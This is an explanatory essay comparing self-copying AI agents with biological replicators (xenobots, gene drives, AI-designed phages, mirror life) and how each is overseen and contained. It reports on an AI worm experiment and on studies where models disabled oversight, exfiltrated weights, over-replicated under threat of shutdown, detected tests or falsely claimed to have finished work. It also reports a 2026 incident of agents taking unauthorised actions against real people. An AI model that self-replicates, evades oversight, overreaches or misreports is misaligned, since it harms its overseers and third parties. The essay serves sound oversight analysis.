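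The copies would also spread slowly. The researchers expect each copy to take a day or more, and the number of infected devices to double every few days. Even so, a worm that doubled every three days, met no resistance and never ran short of targets would spread from one device to two million in 21 doublings, or about nine weeks. Defenders would have a few days to respond to each doubling, far longer than they have had with fast-moving worms, but they would need to notice the worm early.

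The size of the files may offer the best chance of detecting a replicating model. At four bits per weight, a common level of compression, a model with 26 billion weights takes up about 13 gigabytes. Household devices that normally have no reason to exchange data would be sending each other files of about this size, and the researchers suggest that internet providers could detect the traffic and quarantine infected customers. Having to copy its weights is therefore a disadvantage for a replicator, but only if providers look for such traffic and are willing to disconnect paying customers because a device such as a television box is infected.

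Small models are also unreliable in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. After reading Anthropic's research, Saxton put a Google model with 1 billion weights on the small computer that runs the lights at home. The model had three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules and correctly read "about a third" as 33, but it also tried to turn on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one household and a much smaller model than those Anthropic tested, so it proves little about worms. But an agent can't reliably carry out a long series of steps unsupervised if it makes many errors like this.

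Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took a milder view of Anthropic's research, calling it a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. That seems about right. The critics have shown that Anthropic did not demonstrate a self-replicating worm on household devices, but they have made a weaker case that the missing pieces are hard to supply. The main missing piece is a smaller model with enough skill, and small models have been steadily improving.

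### Copying without an instruction

The systems discussed so far were all told to copy themselves or to carry out a step towards it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines self-replication as models creating copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", but the AI Security Institute measures it with tasks that researchers set, such as buying computing power. The tasks show whether a model can carry out such steps, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

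The Fudan team's 2025 study reported cases in which a system copied itself elsewhere without explicit instruction to do so. The AI Security Institute points to research in which leading models tried to disable oversight or move themselves out of human control in pursuit of a goal. It also cites work by Anthropic in which a model, under training that rewarded behaviour at odds with its values, tried to copy out its own weights. The institute infers that models may fail to do this in the wild more from a lack of ability than a lack of motive. That is plausible but goes some way beyond the experiments, in which researchers had built situations where escape would serve the model's goal. The experiments show that such behaviour can occur, but they do not show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

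*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, published in September 2025, tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave agents realistic jobs, such as spreading a workload across servers, and put them under pressure, for example by threatening them with termination. They measured how often the agents made too many copies of themselves, and how large the excess was. More than half of the 21 models exceeded the researchers' safety threshold, a score of 0.5 on their risk scale.

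Nobody had told those agents to make too many copies, but adding copies is a normal part of balancing a workload. Starting twelve copies when four would do is closer to overestimating demand than to escaping, and the owner of the servers can delete the extra eight. The finding is still useful because unwanted copies may well first show up as a larger bill from the cloud provider, and an organisation that doesn't know how many agents it is running would struggle to notice one that has moved elsewhere.

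The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report of July 2025 was less alarming. It sorted models into a green zone for manageable risk, a yellow zone for risk that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red zone in which development or use should stop. For self-replication, it placed most models in the green zone, certain reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) in the yellow, and none in the red. The two results are compatible, because a model can be prone to making extra copies of itself while doing a task without being close to spreading uncontrollably. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found only limited evidence of self-replication outside controlled environments.

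Propensity is hard to measure because models can sometimes tell they are being tested. During *RepliBench*, the AI Security Institute saw models notice that their environment was simulated and then refuse the task. Others skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or said they had finished when they had done nothing. Refusals lower a model's ability score even though it may have been able to do the task. They also make good behaviour hard to interpret, because a model that declines to copy itself when it thinks it is being tested might act differently elsewhere.

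A rule based on propensity would face all these difficulties. Capability is easier to test, and for open-weight models it is also the more urgent concern, because a person can instruct a model to copy itself even if it has no tendency to do so. Anthropic's worm, for example, was carrying out a task that somebody had written for it.

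## Who reviewed the xenobots, and what did the review leave out?

The only reviewers mentioned in the two main papers on xenobots are the people at Tufts University who oversee the use of laboratory animals. Neither paper mentions a review of whether xenobots might copy themselves or what would happen if they did. The omission seems to have done no harm, because xenobots are fragile and depend on researchers for their supplies. But AI systems that copy themselves are even further from what research committees usually look for.

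### What the experiments found

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) introduced the xenobots in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*. Their evolutionary algorithm started with random body shapes made of two kinds of simulated tissue, one that contracts and one that does not. It scored each shape on how far it travelled in simulation, deleted the poor ones and replaced them with altered copies of the better ones. The researchers ran this process 100 times, threw out designs that coped badly with random disturbances or were too hard to build, and made a few of the rest by hand from frog skin and heart cells. The clumps crawled in the direction the simulation had predicted and kept going for days or weeks without food. They could not copy themselves, and the researchers raised reproduction only as a future option that might let such clumps do jobs like digesting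 toxic waste on a large scale.

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) reported the team's next major result, replication, in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*. Earlier xenobots had swept inert particles into heaps as they moved. The team replaced the particles with loose frog stem cells, which stick together, and put twelve round clumps of about 3,000 cells each into a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. When the moving clumps pushed at least 50 loose cells into a pile, the pile could develop into a new swimming clump over five days. Loose cells on their own formed no new clumps, so the parents' movement was responsible. The researchers then moved the offspring to a fresh dish of cells, where the process could start again.

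The spherical clumps completed one round of copying in four of the five trials and two rounds in the fifth. Each round produced fewer and smaller offspring, until they were too small to develop into swimmers. The team then used the algorithm to look for a parent shape that would copy for more rounds. It found a C shape, like Pac-Man, whose mouth gathers loose cells. Three trials with C-shaped parents lasted two, three and four rounds, and the shortest ended early because of a fungal infection. The average rose from 1.2 rounds to 3.

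That is a large improvement, but it rests on eight trials, and C-shaped parents have round offspring, so the shape is not inherited. The extra rounds probably happened because the first offspring were bigger, since their size correlated closely with the number of generations that followed. The algorithm therefore gave the line a better start, but not an improvement it could pass on. A replicator that passed on its improvements would be more worrying.

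The copying also depends on researchers supplying loose cells, and Bongard told Science Friday that it dies out without them. Some of the other limits may be easier to remove. Michael Levin, the biologist who co-led the research at Tufts, says in Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* that his team knows how to feed xenobots and that well-fed ones might make piles indefinitely, though he adds that nobody knows whether they could.

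### Whether this was self-replication

John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, objected that xenobots don't make true copies of themselves, Pioneer Works reports. He argued that the team had only found a better way to get moving clusters of cells to organise other cells into smaller clusters. Some developmental biologists complained that xenobots were not new. For decades, they have studied the "animal cap", a piece of early frog embryo that rounds up into a ball of skin when removed.

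In his team's reply to its critics, Blackiston, who built the clumps, concedes much of this. He agrees that the simplest designs are animal caps and says he does not consider any of the designs organisms. He defends calling such machines robots because he thinks a robot is defined by its design, autonomy and usefulness, whatever its material. In its announcement, the University of Vermont made the bolder claim that xenobots build copies of themselves "again and again", but Kriegman said in the same announcement that it was very hard to get the system to keep reproducing.

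Timmer is right that the copies are poor, but oversight doesn't need a standard of perfect copying. The round clumps produced other swimming clumps, and some of those made more, so they were replicators for a round or two, with a lot of help. What to call them also matters in practice, because people who write rules for research rely on categories such as animals, organisms and genetically modified cells, and xenobots fit awkwardly into all of these.

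### Who approved the work, and for what

In 2021, Kriegman and colleagues wrote that Tufts' Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee and its Department of Laboratory Animal Medicine had approved "all animal use" under a numbered protocol. The 2020 paper cites an earlier protocol from the same two bodies for using frog embryos as donor tissue.

US research institutions have animal-care committees to oversee work with live vertebrates. The committees ask whether a project needs animals, whether it could use fewer, how the researchers will house them and limit their pain, and whether the staff are properly trained. For xenobots, these questions mostly concern the frogs that supply the eggs. A project could use the same number of frogs and treat them the same way whether the cells formed one clump or four generations of clumps, so a committee could do this job well without considering replication.

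The University of Vermont made a broader claim, that xenobots had been "vetted by federal, state and institutional ethics experts", but did not name any of them. The institutional experts were presumably the Tufts committee. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for part of the work and may have carried out a federal review, but neither paper describes one. The state experts are harder to identify. These reviews may well have taken place, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement what the experts considered, or whether they asked about copying.

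The team also had informal advice from Jeantine Lunshof, a philosopher at Harvard's Wyss Institute. In an interview with Agapakis (2020), she described scientists coming to her desk with questions like "Am I crossing a line there?" Such advice can come early and cover matters that no committee is set up to review, but it depends on a scientist noticing that there is something to ask.

In the same July 2020 interview, Lunshof said that giving xenobots the ability to reproduce "will require extensive multidisciplinary deliberation". She expected it to raise questions somewhat like those about gene drives, genetic elements that spread through a population by raising their own odds of being inherited. The paper on replication, published sixteen months later, mentions no such deliberation.

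There may have been no obvious moment to call a meeting. Lunshof was talking about engineering an ability to reproduce, which suggests a deliberate project, whereas the team got replication by replacing the particles in the dish with cells. Levin, Bongard and Lunshof had themselves recommended in 2020 that researchers limit surprises by making small changes in a highly controlled setting and monitoring the results, and this was a change of about that size. The advice worked in that the new behaviour appeared in a dish, where it could do no damage, but following it gave nobody a reason to meet beforehand.

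### What the ethicists asked for

Little of the research literature dealt with such questions. In *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* (2024), Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues searched for publications on robots that combine living and artificial parts. Of the 1,648 they found, 11 had a word such as "ethics" in the title or abstract, and only five of those were relevant. The exceptions included two short pieces on xenobots, one by Levin, Bongard and Lunshof and the other by Simon Coghlan and Kobi Leins of the University of Melbourne.

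In *Living Robots*, a letter to the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Coghlan and Leins (2020) accepted that xenobots could not reproduce but considered future versions that might. They warned that such versions could damage the environment if they escaped or were released, for example by interfering with the life cycles of natural organisms. They also raised the possibility of weapons, of amateurs making biological robots in garages, and of future versions with nervous systems becoming sentient.

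Coghlan and Leins returned to the subject in *Will self-replicating 'xenobots' cure diseases, yield new bioweapons* (2021), a week or so after the team reported replication. They pointed out that international treaties already ban hostile uses, but found other uses "less clearly regulated". They did not think current xenobots were too dangerous to study, although later ones might be. As a precedent, they cited a 2017 report from the US national academies on human genome editing, which accepted changes that pass to later generations only for compelling medical purposes and under strict oversight. This is a good precedent because those conditions depend on what the edit will do in later generations, not only on the tools used to make it.

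Levin, Bongard and Lunshof were less worried. In 2020 they put the risk of misuse far below that of viruses and gene drives, which already reproduce well in nature, and they preferred vigorous research to restrictions. They also thought that anyone planning to introduce such machines into the environment must consider their lifespan and ability to reproduce, and that longer-lived versions would need a kill switch. After the xenobots replicated, Bongard told the University of Vermont that there was a "moral imperative" to learn how to control replication, including how to "douse" and "exaggerate" it. He has a point, since it is hard to learn how to stop a process without also learning what makes it stronger. But researchers could say the same about almost any replicator, including much more dangerous ones, so this argument isn't enough to decide which experiments should go ahead.

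In a paper by Blackiston and colleagues, Kriegman says the carbon footprint of the computer simulations is arguably the most pressing ethical concern in xenobot research. That view isn't absurd, since xenobots are clumps of cells that die out after a few rounds of replication in a dish.

Mestre and colleagues conclude that the existing system of research ethics is necessary but not sufficient for this field. They call for risk assessments, attention to social and environmental harm, a commitment to the common good, discussion across disciplines, public participation and better public understanding of the technology. These are sensible aims, but none identifies which experiments need someone else's permission, and none is specifically about replication. The paper also mentions an earlier suggestion by one of its authors to start from existing synthetic biology policies. That would not help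 much with xenobots if those policies apply only to genetically engineered material.

### Why US biosafety rules may not reach xenobots

The best-known U.S. rules of this kind are the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines. They require each institution they cover to have a biosafety committee that reviews experiments before they begin. The guidelines apply to institutions that NIH supports, so a university project funded by DARPA could still be covered.

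According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the NIH Guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that people have joined together or made) and with organisms and viruses that contain them. The xenobots that copied themselves were made of frog cells with an unaltered genome, so their material apparently would not have brought the experiment before a biosafety committee.

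The Guidelines were more likely to apply to the earlier xenobots, which could not copy themselves, than to the later ones, which could. In 2020, Kriegman and colleagues injected some of the embryos with synthetic RNA, in some cases to suppress the tiny beating hairs that would otherwise have moved the clumps and in others to make heart tissue glow. The Guidelines have exemptions, so these injections may not have needed a committee's approval.

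NIH is replacing the Guidelines. When it began in September 2025, NIH said it would address risks beyond recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, asked NIH to add naturally occurring disease agents, toxins and "other biological materials where oversight gaps may exist". NIH published a draft in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October.

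The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves at least one of the following: microbes or parasites that cause human disease; genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms other than plants; toxins or prions; or cells or organisms containing any of these. It has no open-ended category for other materials, although NIH asked for comments on gaps it had missed.

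The 2021 xenobots would meet neither part of the test, since they pose no evident risk to human health and contain nothing on the list. The draft's definition of genetic modification includes putting nucleic acids into a cell if the cell can translate them into protein. That appears to describe the 2020 injections, so the older xenobots would again come closer to being covered.

The draft's definition of a "novel agent or organism" reads as if NIH wrote it with xenobots in mind, but it does not widen the policy's scope. The term means something deliberately designed that does not exist in nature, and NIH's examples include organisms that come from synthetic biology combined with artificial intelligence. The definition matters mainly when a committee has to ask NIH how to contain a new agent, and the draft uses "biological agent" to mean a microbe or parasite that causes human disease.

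The health test also excludes much of what worried Coghlan and Leins. The policy would not cover a replicator that harmed only pond life. It also would not cover deliberately releasing one, because the draft applies only to work inside laboratories.

### Material or ability to copy

A review trigger based on material has a big practical advantage. Scientists know before they start whether they will use recombinant DNA, but they may not know whether what they are making will copy itself. The xenobot team had to run experiments to find out.

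The ability to copy is also too common to trigger review by itself. Bacteria, yeast and cultured cells can all copy themselves, and a committee that had to examine everything that replicates would spend its time on routine microbiology. NIH wants to reduce that kind of work. Under its draft rules, a single committee member could approve certain low-risk experiments, including some with genetically modified microbes (NIH, 2026).

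But what something is made of can be a poor guide to how it will behave. Levin's group has also made anthrobots, small swimming clumps of human lung cells. *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes growing each one from a single adult cell with an unmodified genome. The method makes large numbers in parallel, without sculpting. About half of the 2,281 clumps examined never swam. Those that did could cross a scratch in a sheet of human nerve cells in a dish, and they prompted the gap to close. Anthrobots live for 45 to 60 days, compared with 10 to 14 for round xenobots.

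Anthrobots build themselves, but the experiments did not show them building other anthrobots. A reviewer concerned with material would probably worry more about anthrobots than xenobots, because anthrobots are human tissue, which raises questions about consent and medical safety, and doctors might one day put them into patients. Xenobots would be the greater worry for a reviewer concerned with replication, which raises the question of spread. Both concerns are reasonable, but a single trigger for review is unlikely to address both well.

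NIH already combines the two approaches in places. NIH (2024) amended the Guidelines to add containment and risk-assessment requirements for laboratory work on organisms with gene drives. Under the NIH draft, a committee reviewing such work would need a member or consultant who understands ecological risk. For clinical research, NIH would require committee approval for products "capable of shedding, replicating, or integrating". The current rule depends instead on whether the product contains recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. The draft also covers prions, which are misfolded proteins that have no genes but can propagate themselves and cause brain disease.

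These examples show that regulators can write rules about copying. But each policy already covers the experiment for some other reason, such as a genetic modification, a disease or a human patient, and the ability to spread then helps determine how much scrutiny the experiment gets. The policies don't cover software or xenobots made of unmodified cells, even if these can copy themselves.

A better trigger for review would depend on whether the experiment is meant to create a replicator or make an existing one copy itself more, and whether the copies could find what they need outside the laboratory. The 2021 experiment would meet the first condition because the algorithm scored each design by how many generations it produced. It would fail the second because ponds don't contain supplies of loose frog stem cells. A brief review that recorded this would have been enough. An AI agent that researchers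 told to copy itself on a network connected to the internet would meet both conditions and deserve a much closer review.

Asking about the surroundings would also have drawn attention to the switch from particles to cells, which asking only about the clumps would not have done. But it would not catch replication that nobody expected. For that, researchers would have to be required to pause and report when something begins to copy itself. Under a related rule in the NIH draft, researchers must get approval from a committee or its delegate before making any change that could affect the original safety assessment.

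For AI, the closest equivalent to a material trigger would be model size. It has the same advantage, since developers know a model's size in advance. It also has the same defect, because a rule for only the largest models would not have covered Anthropic's experiments with small ones, which are harder to shut down.

### Who would see a software replicator

NIH describes three kinds of committee as the pillars of oversight for biomedical research: one protects study participants, one protects animals and one deals with biohazards. A computer scientist who tests a self-copying agent on a university's own servers may not need approval from any of them. The committee for human participants would have a role if, for example, the agent tried to trick real people into giving it money, but its main concern would be those people, not the copies. The university's computer security office would care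 about a worm on its network, but it does not normally approve research plans, so it might first learn of the experiment from a security alert.

The NIH draft would let a university give its biosafety committee duties beyond those in the policy, and these could include reviewing software. But the draft asks for members who understand biological safety and physical containment, and someone who can choose the right biosafety level for a virus may not be able to tell whether a test network is properly isolated.

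The committee's procedures would be easier to borrow. It must have at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. Nobody may help approve a project they take part in or have a financial interest in. The institution has to publish the minutes, and approval lasts three years at most. An AI company's own safety or security staff are the people most likely to see a self-copying experiment in advance. They may understand the system far better than any university committee would, but they work for the organisation that wants the results. No general research rule like NIH's requires them to bring in two outsiders.

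A committee overseeing a program that copies itself in minutes would also have to decide in advance when to stop the program and who would do it. Each round of xenobot replication takes about a week, so even a committee that met monthly could step in before the fifth round.

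## How are spreading organisms contained, and would the same methods hold AI?

Biologists use several barriers at once to contain organisms that spread. They work in controlled rooms, alter the organism so that it can't live elsewhere, and in rare cases decide not to make it. Their practices of combining barriers that fail for different reasons and reassessing the risk when the work changes suit AI well. Their measurements are harder to apply to AI, because a bacterium gets past a barrier by chance, while an AI agent may look for a way around it.

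### How laboratories choose a biosafety level

Each of the four biosafety levels includes the precautions of the levels below it. At level 1, people work on organisms such as harmless strains of *E. coli* at an open bench, with basic hygiene. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as *Salmonella* and HIV. According to Lab Manager's *What Are Biosafety Levels?*, it adds controlled access, immunisation, decontamination procedures and biosafety cabinets, which are enclosed workspaces with filtered air. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Fans keep air flowing into the laboratory, not out of it, and staff do all open work in cabinets. Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, adds an isolated zone and either full-body suits with their own air supply or completely sealed cabinets.

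Biosafety levels apply to laboratory work rather than to organisms, although people often speak of "a level 4 virus". A risk assessment determines the level, according to Lab Manager, and one organism can call for different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration. A hospital laboratory can test blood for HIV at level 2, while a laboratory that grows the virus in large, concentrated batches would normally need level 3. Organisms are ranked separately, in four risk groups. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* summarizes groups 2 to 4 as "Don't Touch It!", "Don't Breathe It!" and "Don't Do It!" In a draft of its laboratory manual, the World Health Organization (WHO) complained that people had come to think an organism's risk group fixes the laboratory's level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are.

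The American definitions come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with NIH. Its editors call it advisory and don't intend it as a regulation, although they know some people use it as one. They say they rely on risk assessment because no single document could list every combination of hazard and precaution.

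### Gene drives and independent barriers

Biosafety levels give less guidance on an organism that is harmless to the person handling it but could change a wild population. A fruit fly with a gene drive is the standard example. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

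In a population of steady size, each animal leaves two surviving offspring on average, so a gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers has a reproduction number of about 1. A perfect drive has a reproduction number of about 2 while it is rare. It can spread even if it harms its carriers, provided they have more than half as many offspring as other animals. A few escaped flies could be enough to start the spread.

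When new gene-editing tools made such drives much easier to build, 27 researchers proposed precautions in *Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory* (Akbari, Bellen and colleagues, 2015), published in *Science*. They disagreed about which precautions were needed, but they agreed that any single strategy could fail and unanimously recommended combining several stringent ones whenever possible.

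To contain a gene drive, researchers can work where an escaped animal would not survive the climate or find a mate, or they can use a laboratory strain that can't breed with wild animals. They can also alter the drive itself, and Akbari and colleagues list two ways to do this. Researchers can separate the components that the drive needs, so that it can't keep spreading on its own, or aim it at an artificial DNA sequence that wild organisms don't have. These barriers fail for different reasons. If someone drops a vial of flies in a car park, the laboratory's locked door no longer helps, but a drive aimed at an artificial sequence still has no target in wild flies.

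Champer, Lee and colleagues (2019) found, in *Molecular safeguarding of CRISPR gene drive experiments*, that drives with either of the two molecular safeguards performed much like standard ones. This removed the best excuse for leaving the safeguards out, which was that experiments on a safer drive would reveal little about a standard one.

In 2024, NIH added requirements for laboratory work on organisms that carry a gene drive. The work needs a biosafety committee's approval and at least level 2 containment, even if the unmodified animal would need only level 1.

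Developers who hope to release a gene drive, such as one against malaria mosquitoes, usually plan to test it in stages. They move from the laboratory to large cages, then to small trials at isolated sites such as islands, and decide at each stage whether to go on. A drive that spreads without limit may turn the first outdoor trial into a full release, so a cautious developer would first test versions that die out after some generations.

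### Limits built into the organism

Biologists have tried to make microbes that can't live outside the laboratory since the earliest days of gene cloning. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* describes a strain from that period, *E. coli* χ1776, which lacked genes for making two substances it needed, so researchers had to supply them. This approach can fail because a bacterium in soil or sewage can sometimes get what it needs from nearby organisms, living or dead.

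Researchers have made bacteria that depend on an amino acid not found in nature. Others have built kill switches, which are genes that poison the cell unless a particular signal is present. Both can fail through mutation. The usual measure of containment is the escape rate, the fraction of cells that grow without the nutrient or signal. NIH's recommended ceiling is one cell in 100 million, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*.

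A litre of dense bacterial culture holds about a trillion cells, so even at the NIH ceiling of one escapee per 100 million cells, the expected number of escapees is 10,000. A 10,000-litre industrial tank at the same density would hold 100 million.

Some systems fail far more often than the ceiling allows. In *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid*, a kill switch tied to an artificial amino acid failed about once in 71,000 cell divisions. Growing a trillion cells from one takes about a trillion divisions, which would allow about 14 million separate escapes at that rate. In the 2026 paper *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes*, 18 strains that depended on the drug theophylline had measured escape rates of about 2 to 29 per million. Most of those figures were at the test's detection limit, so the true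 rates may be lower.

Other strains escape far less often. In *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis*, strains of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* escaped at a rate below 367 cells in a trillion over 15 days. The best results come from recoded bacteria, whose genomes have been rewritten to free one of the three-letter "words" in the genetic code to stand for an artificial amino acid. That word is then put into genes the cell can't live without. *A Metagenome-Based Methodology to Track Genomically Recoded Strains* cites escape rates below 100 cells in a trillion for such bacteria. One strain, with the word in three essential genes, had no detectable escapees, according to the review *Genetic Code Expansion*.

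Whether an escape rate is "undetectable" depends on how many cells the test included. If none of *N* cells escapes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. A test of 10 billion cells with no escapees is therefore compatible with a rate of about 300 per trillion.

Combining barriers helps much more than improving one. If two barriers each fail for one cell in 100 million, and the failures are independent, both fail for one cell in 10 quadrillion. A trillion-cell culture would then have about a one in 10,000 chance of producing an escapee. This calculation does not hold if one mutation can defeat both barriers, which is why Akbari and colleagues wanted barriers of different kinds.

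An escaped cell also has to survive and compete outside the laboratory. *A Metagenome-Based Methodology* describes laboratory incubations that closely imitated natural fresh water, in which a recoded *E. coli* strain competed poorly and did not easily pass its altered genes to the local microbes. Its reproduction number outside the laboratory was probably below 1. The paper notes that there is less evidence from real rivers and soils.

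### Viruses designed by AI

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute announced the first working virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria. The researchers tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked, according to the version of their paper that *Science* published in August 2026 (King, Driscoll and colleagues, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*).

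The researchers used several safeguards. They chose a much-studied phage as their template and a harmless strain of *E. coli* as its host. They worked at the biosafety level appropriate to both and took further precautions. Juli Peretó, a biochemist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, said these went beyond what the law requires. The researchers also left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the design models' initial training data, and they report that this prevented one of the models from designing such viruses, including those that infect people.

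The choice of organism was the most dependable of these safeguards, because a phage that escapes the lab still can't infect a person, but it protects only that experiment. The training-data exclusion is meant to limit what later users can do with the model, and it is less certain to hold. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that the public health researchers Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke called the exclusion "commendable" but warned that further training could partly undo it. They considered it an open question how easy that would be. Common Dreams also quotes them as saying that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists, while "the governance to safely steer it does not".

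Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist, was less worried. He told Science Media Centre Spain that each genome still has to be tested in a laboratory and that most fail. That requirement is a safeguard, because a virus design is harmless until somebody makes the virus. Self-copying AI has no equivalent safeguard, since a copied program needs only a computer to run on.

King and colleagues recommend that future teams consult both safety and security professionals throughout a project. Continued consultation matters because the phages in King's study kept mutating and exchanging genetic material during the experiments, so a review of the designs alone could not have covered everything that ended up in the flask.

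### Deciding not to build mirror life

Many molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the ability to do so is probably at least a decade away, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

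Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to recognise molecules of the normal handedness, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics would not work on it either. In December 2024, 38 scientists set out the danger in *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., 2024) concludes that unless compelling evidence of safety emerges, mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created". Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala had herself worked towards mirror cells.

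The clause about biocontainment rules out even a mirror bacterium that depends on an artificial nutrient. The escape rates of recoded *E. coli* are reassuring partly because an escapee would have to compete with other microbes and survive the viruses and predators that attack bacteria. If a mirror bacterium faced few such enemies, even 100 escapees in a trillion would be too many. And once one group had shown how to make the organism, another could make it without the built-in limit.

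David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is weak, since some mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in animals. He also thinks that several common antibiotics would work against the bacteria and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He may be right, but the known benefits of mirror bacteria are so small that we would lose little by not making them. WHO says that their main use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for drugs, which chemists could make without them.

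Support for restraint on mirror life has spread since 2024. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a statement at a 2025 conference marking the Asilomar anniversary opposed making mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reports that the US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have jointly declared that such organisms should never be created, and that the UK government has committed to work on identifying and reducing the risks. News of a possible way to detect mirror life came in November, as Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. None of these developments legally bans making mirror life, but the options under discussion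 include a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on how much mirror DNA companies may sell.

The scientists still disagree about where research should stop. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, which would assemble a mirror cell's proteins. Some researchers want one to make drugs, while others consider it too large a step towards a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company working on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should not be set "just before the final bad outcome", because crossing it even slightly would then put the world at risk.

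Oehm also thinks this debate is easier than most, because mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and of little use. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, quoted by UNU, similarly rates the risks of the molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". Scientists can therefore stop short of making anything that replicates and lose little. A similar limit on AI would sacrifice more, because an agent would copy itself by installing software, renting servers and moving large files, which are also ordinary jobs that customers pay agents to do. There also isn't a decade to prepare, given what open-weight models have already done in tests.

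### What Anthropic borrowed from biosafety

AI companies have borrowed more from the biosafety levels than from the decision on mirror life. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, which it said were loosely modelled on biosafety levels. Anthropic adopted the numbered levels and the principle that precautions should increase with the hazard. It also committed to having the precautions for each level in place before training or releasing a model that needed them. Anthropic has since changed which abilities trigger each level, and its current rules define them.

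Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, criticised the policy that year in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* for its vague definitions and for not stating how much risk was acceptable. NIH's limit of one escapee in 100 million cells may be too lenient for a large tank, but a laboratory can at least test whether a strain meets it.

The original AI Safety Levels also applied mainly to models, which is close to the misconception WHO complained about. The same model can be a small hazard when it answers questions and a much larger one when it has a command line, a budget and an internet connection. Anthropic's 2024 revision moved closer to biological practice by using the levels to describe sets of safeguards.

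Another difference is that Anthropic wrote its own levels and judged for itself which one a model needed, without the outside members that NIH requires on a biosafety committee. Anthropic's policy is also voluntary, but the American biosafety manual is likewise only advisory.

Laboratory and AI precautions differ most in their purpose. A level 3 laboratory keeps organisms inside and does not release samples to the public. Anthropic first applied its own level 3 in May 2025 so that it could release a model to customers. The safeguards were mainly meant to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights or getting help with weapons. Those aims are sensible, but they are closer to protecting a germ collection from thieves than to keeping the germs from escaping. Containing a self-copying agent would require limits on what the agent itself can reach.

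### Barriers against something that can reason

Bacteria escape containment through random mutation. They don't learn from failed attempts, so an escape rate measured on one day is a fair guide to the rate a few days later. It is therefore reasonable to estimate the number of escapes by multiplying the rate by the number of cells.

The same calculation is unreliable for AI agents. Agents built on the same model share its abilities, so a way out that works for one will often work for the rest. A thousand trials that went well may all have tested the same easy situation. An agent can also be more likely to attempt escape when its task is hard or its instructions are bad. Two barriers that would fail independently with a bacterium may fail together with an agent, which could find one password that opens both.

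AI agents are in some ways easier to contain than microbes. They can follow an instruction to stay where they are, which no bacterium can. Disconnecting a computer from all networks also blocks software more completely than any filter blocks microbes, though it rules out many useful experiments.

An agent that reasons about its surroundings can reach wrong conclusions about them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated setting that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. This is useful for testing, but an agent that can't tell a simulation from the real world may also treat real people as part of an exercise.

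Something similar may have happened in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI found no resulting harm. A human reviewer outside the institute blocked the most serious attempt.

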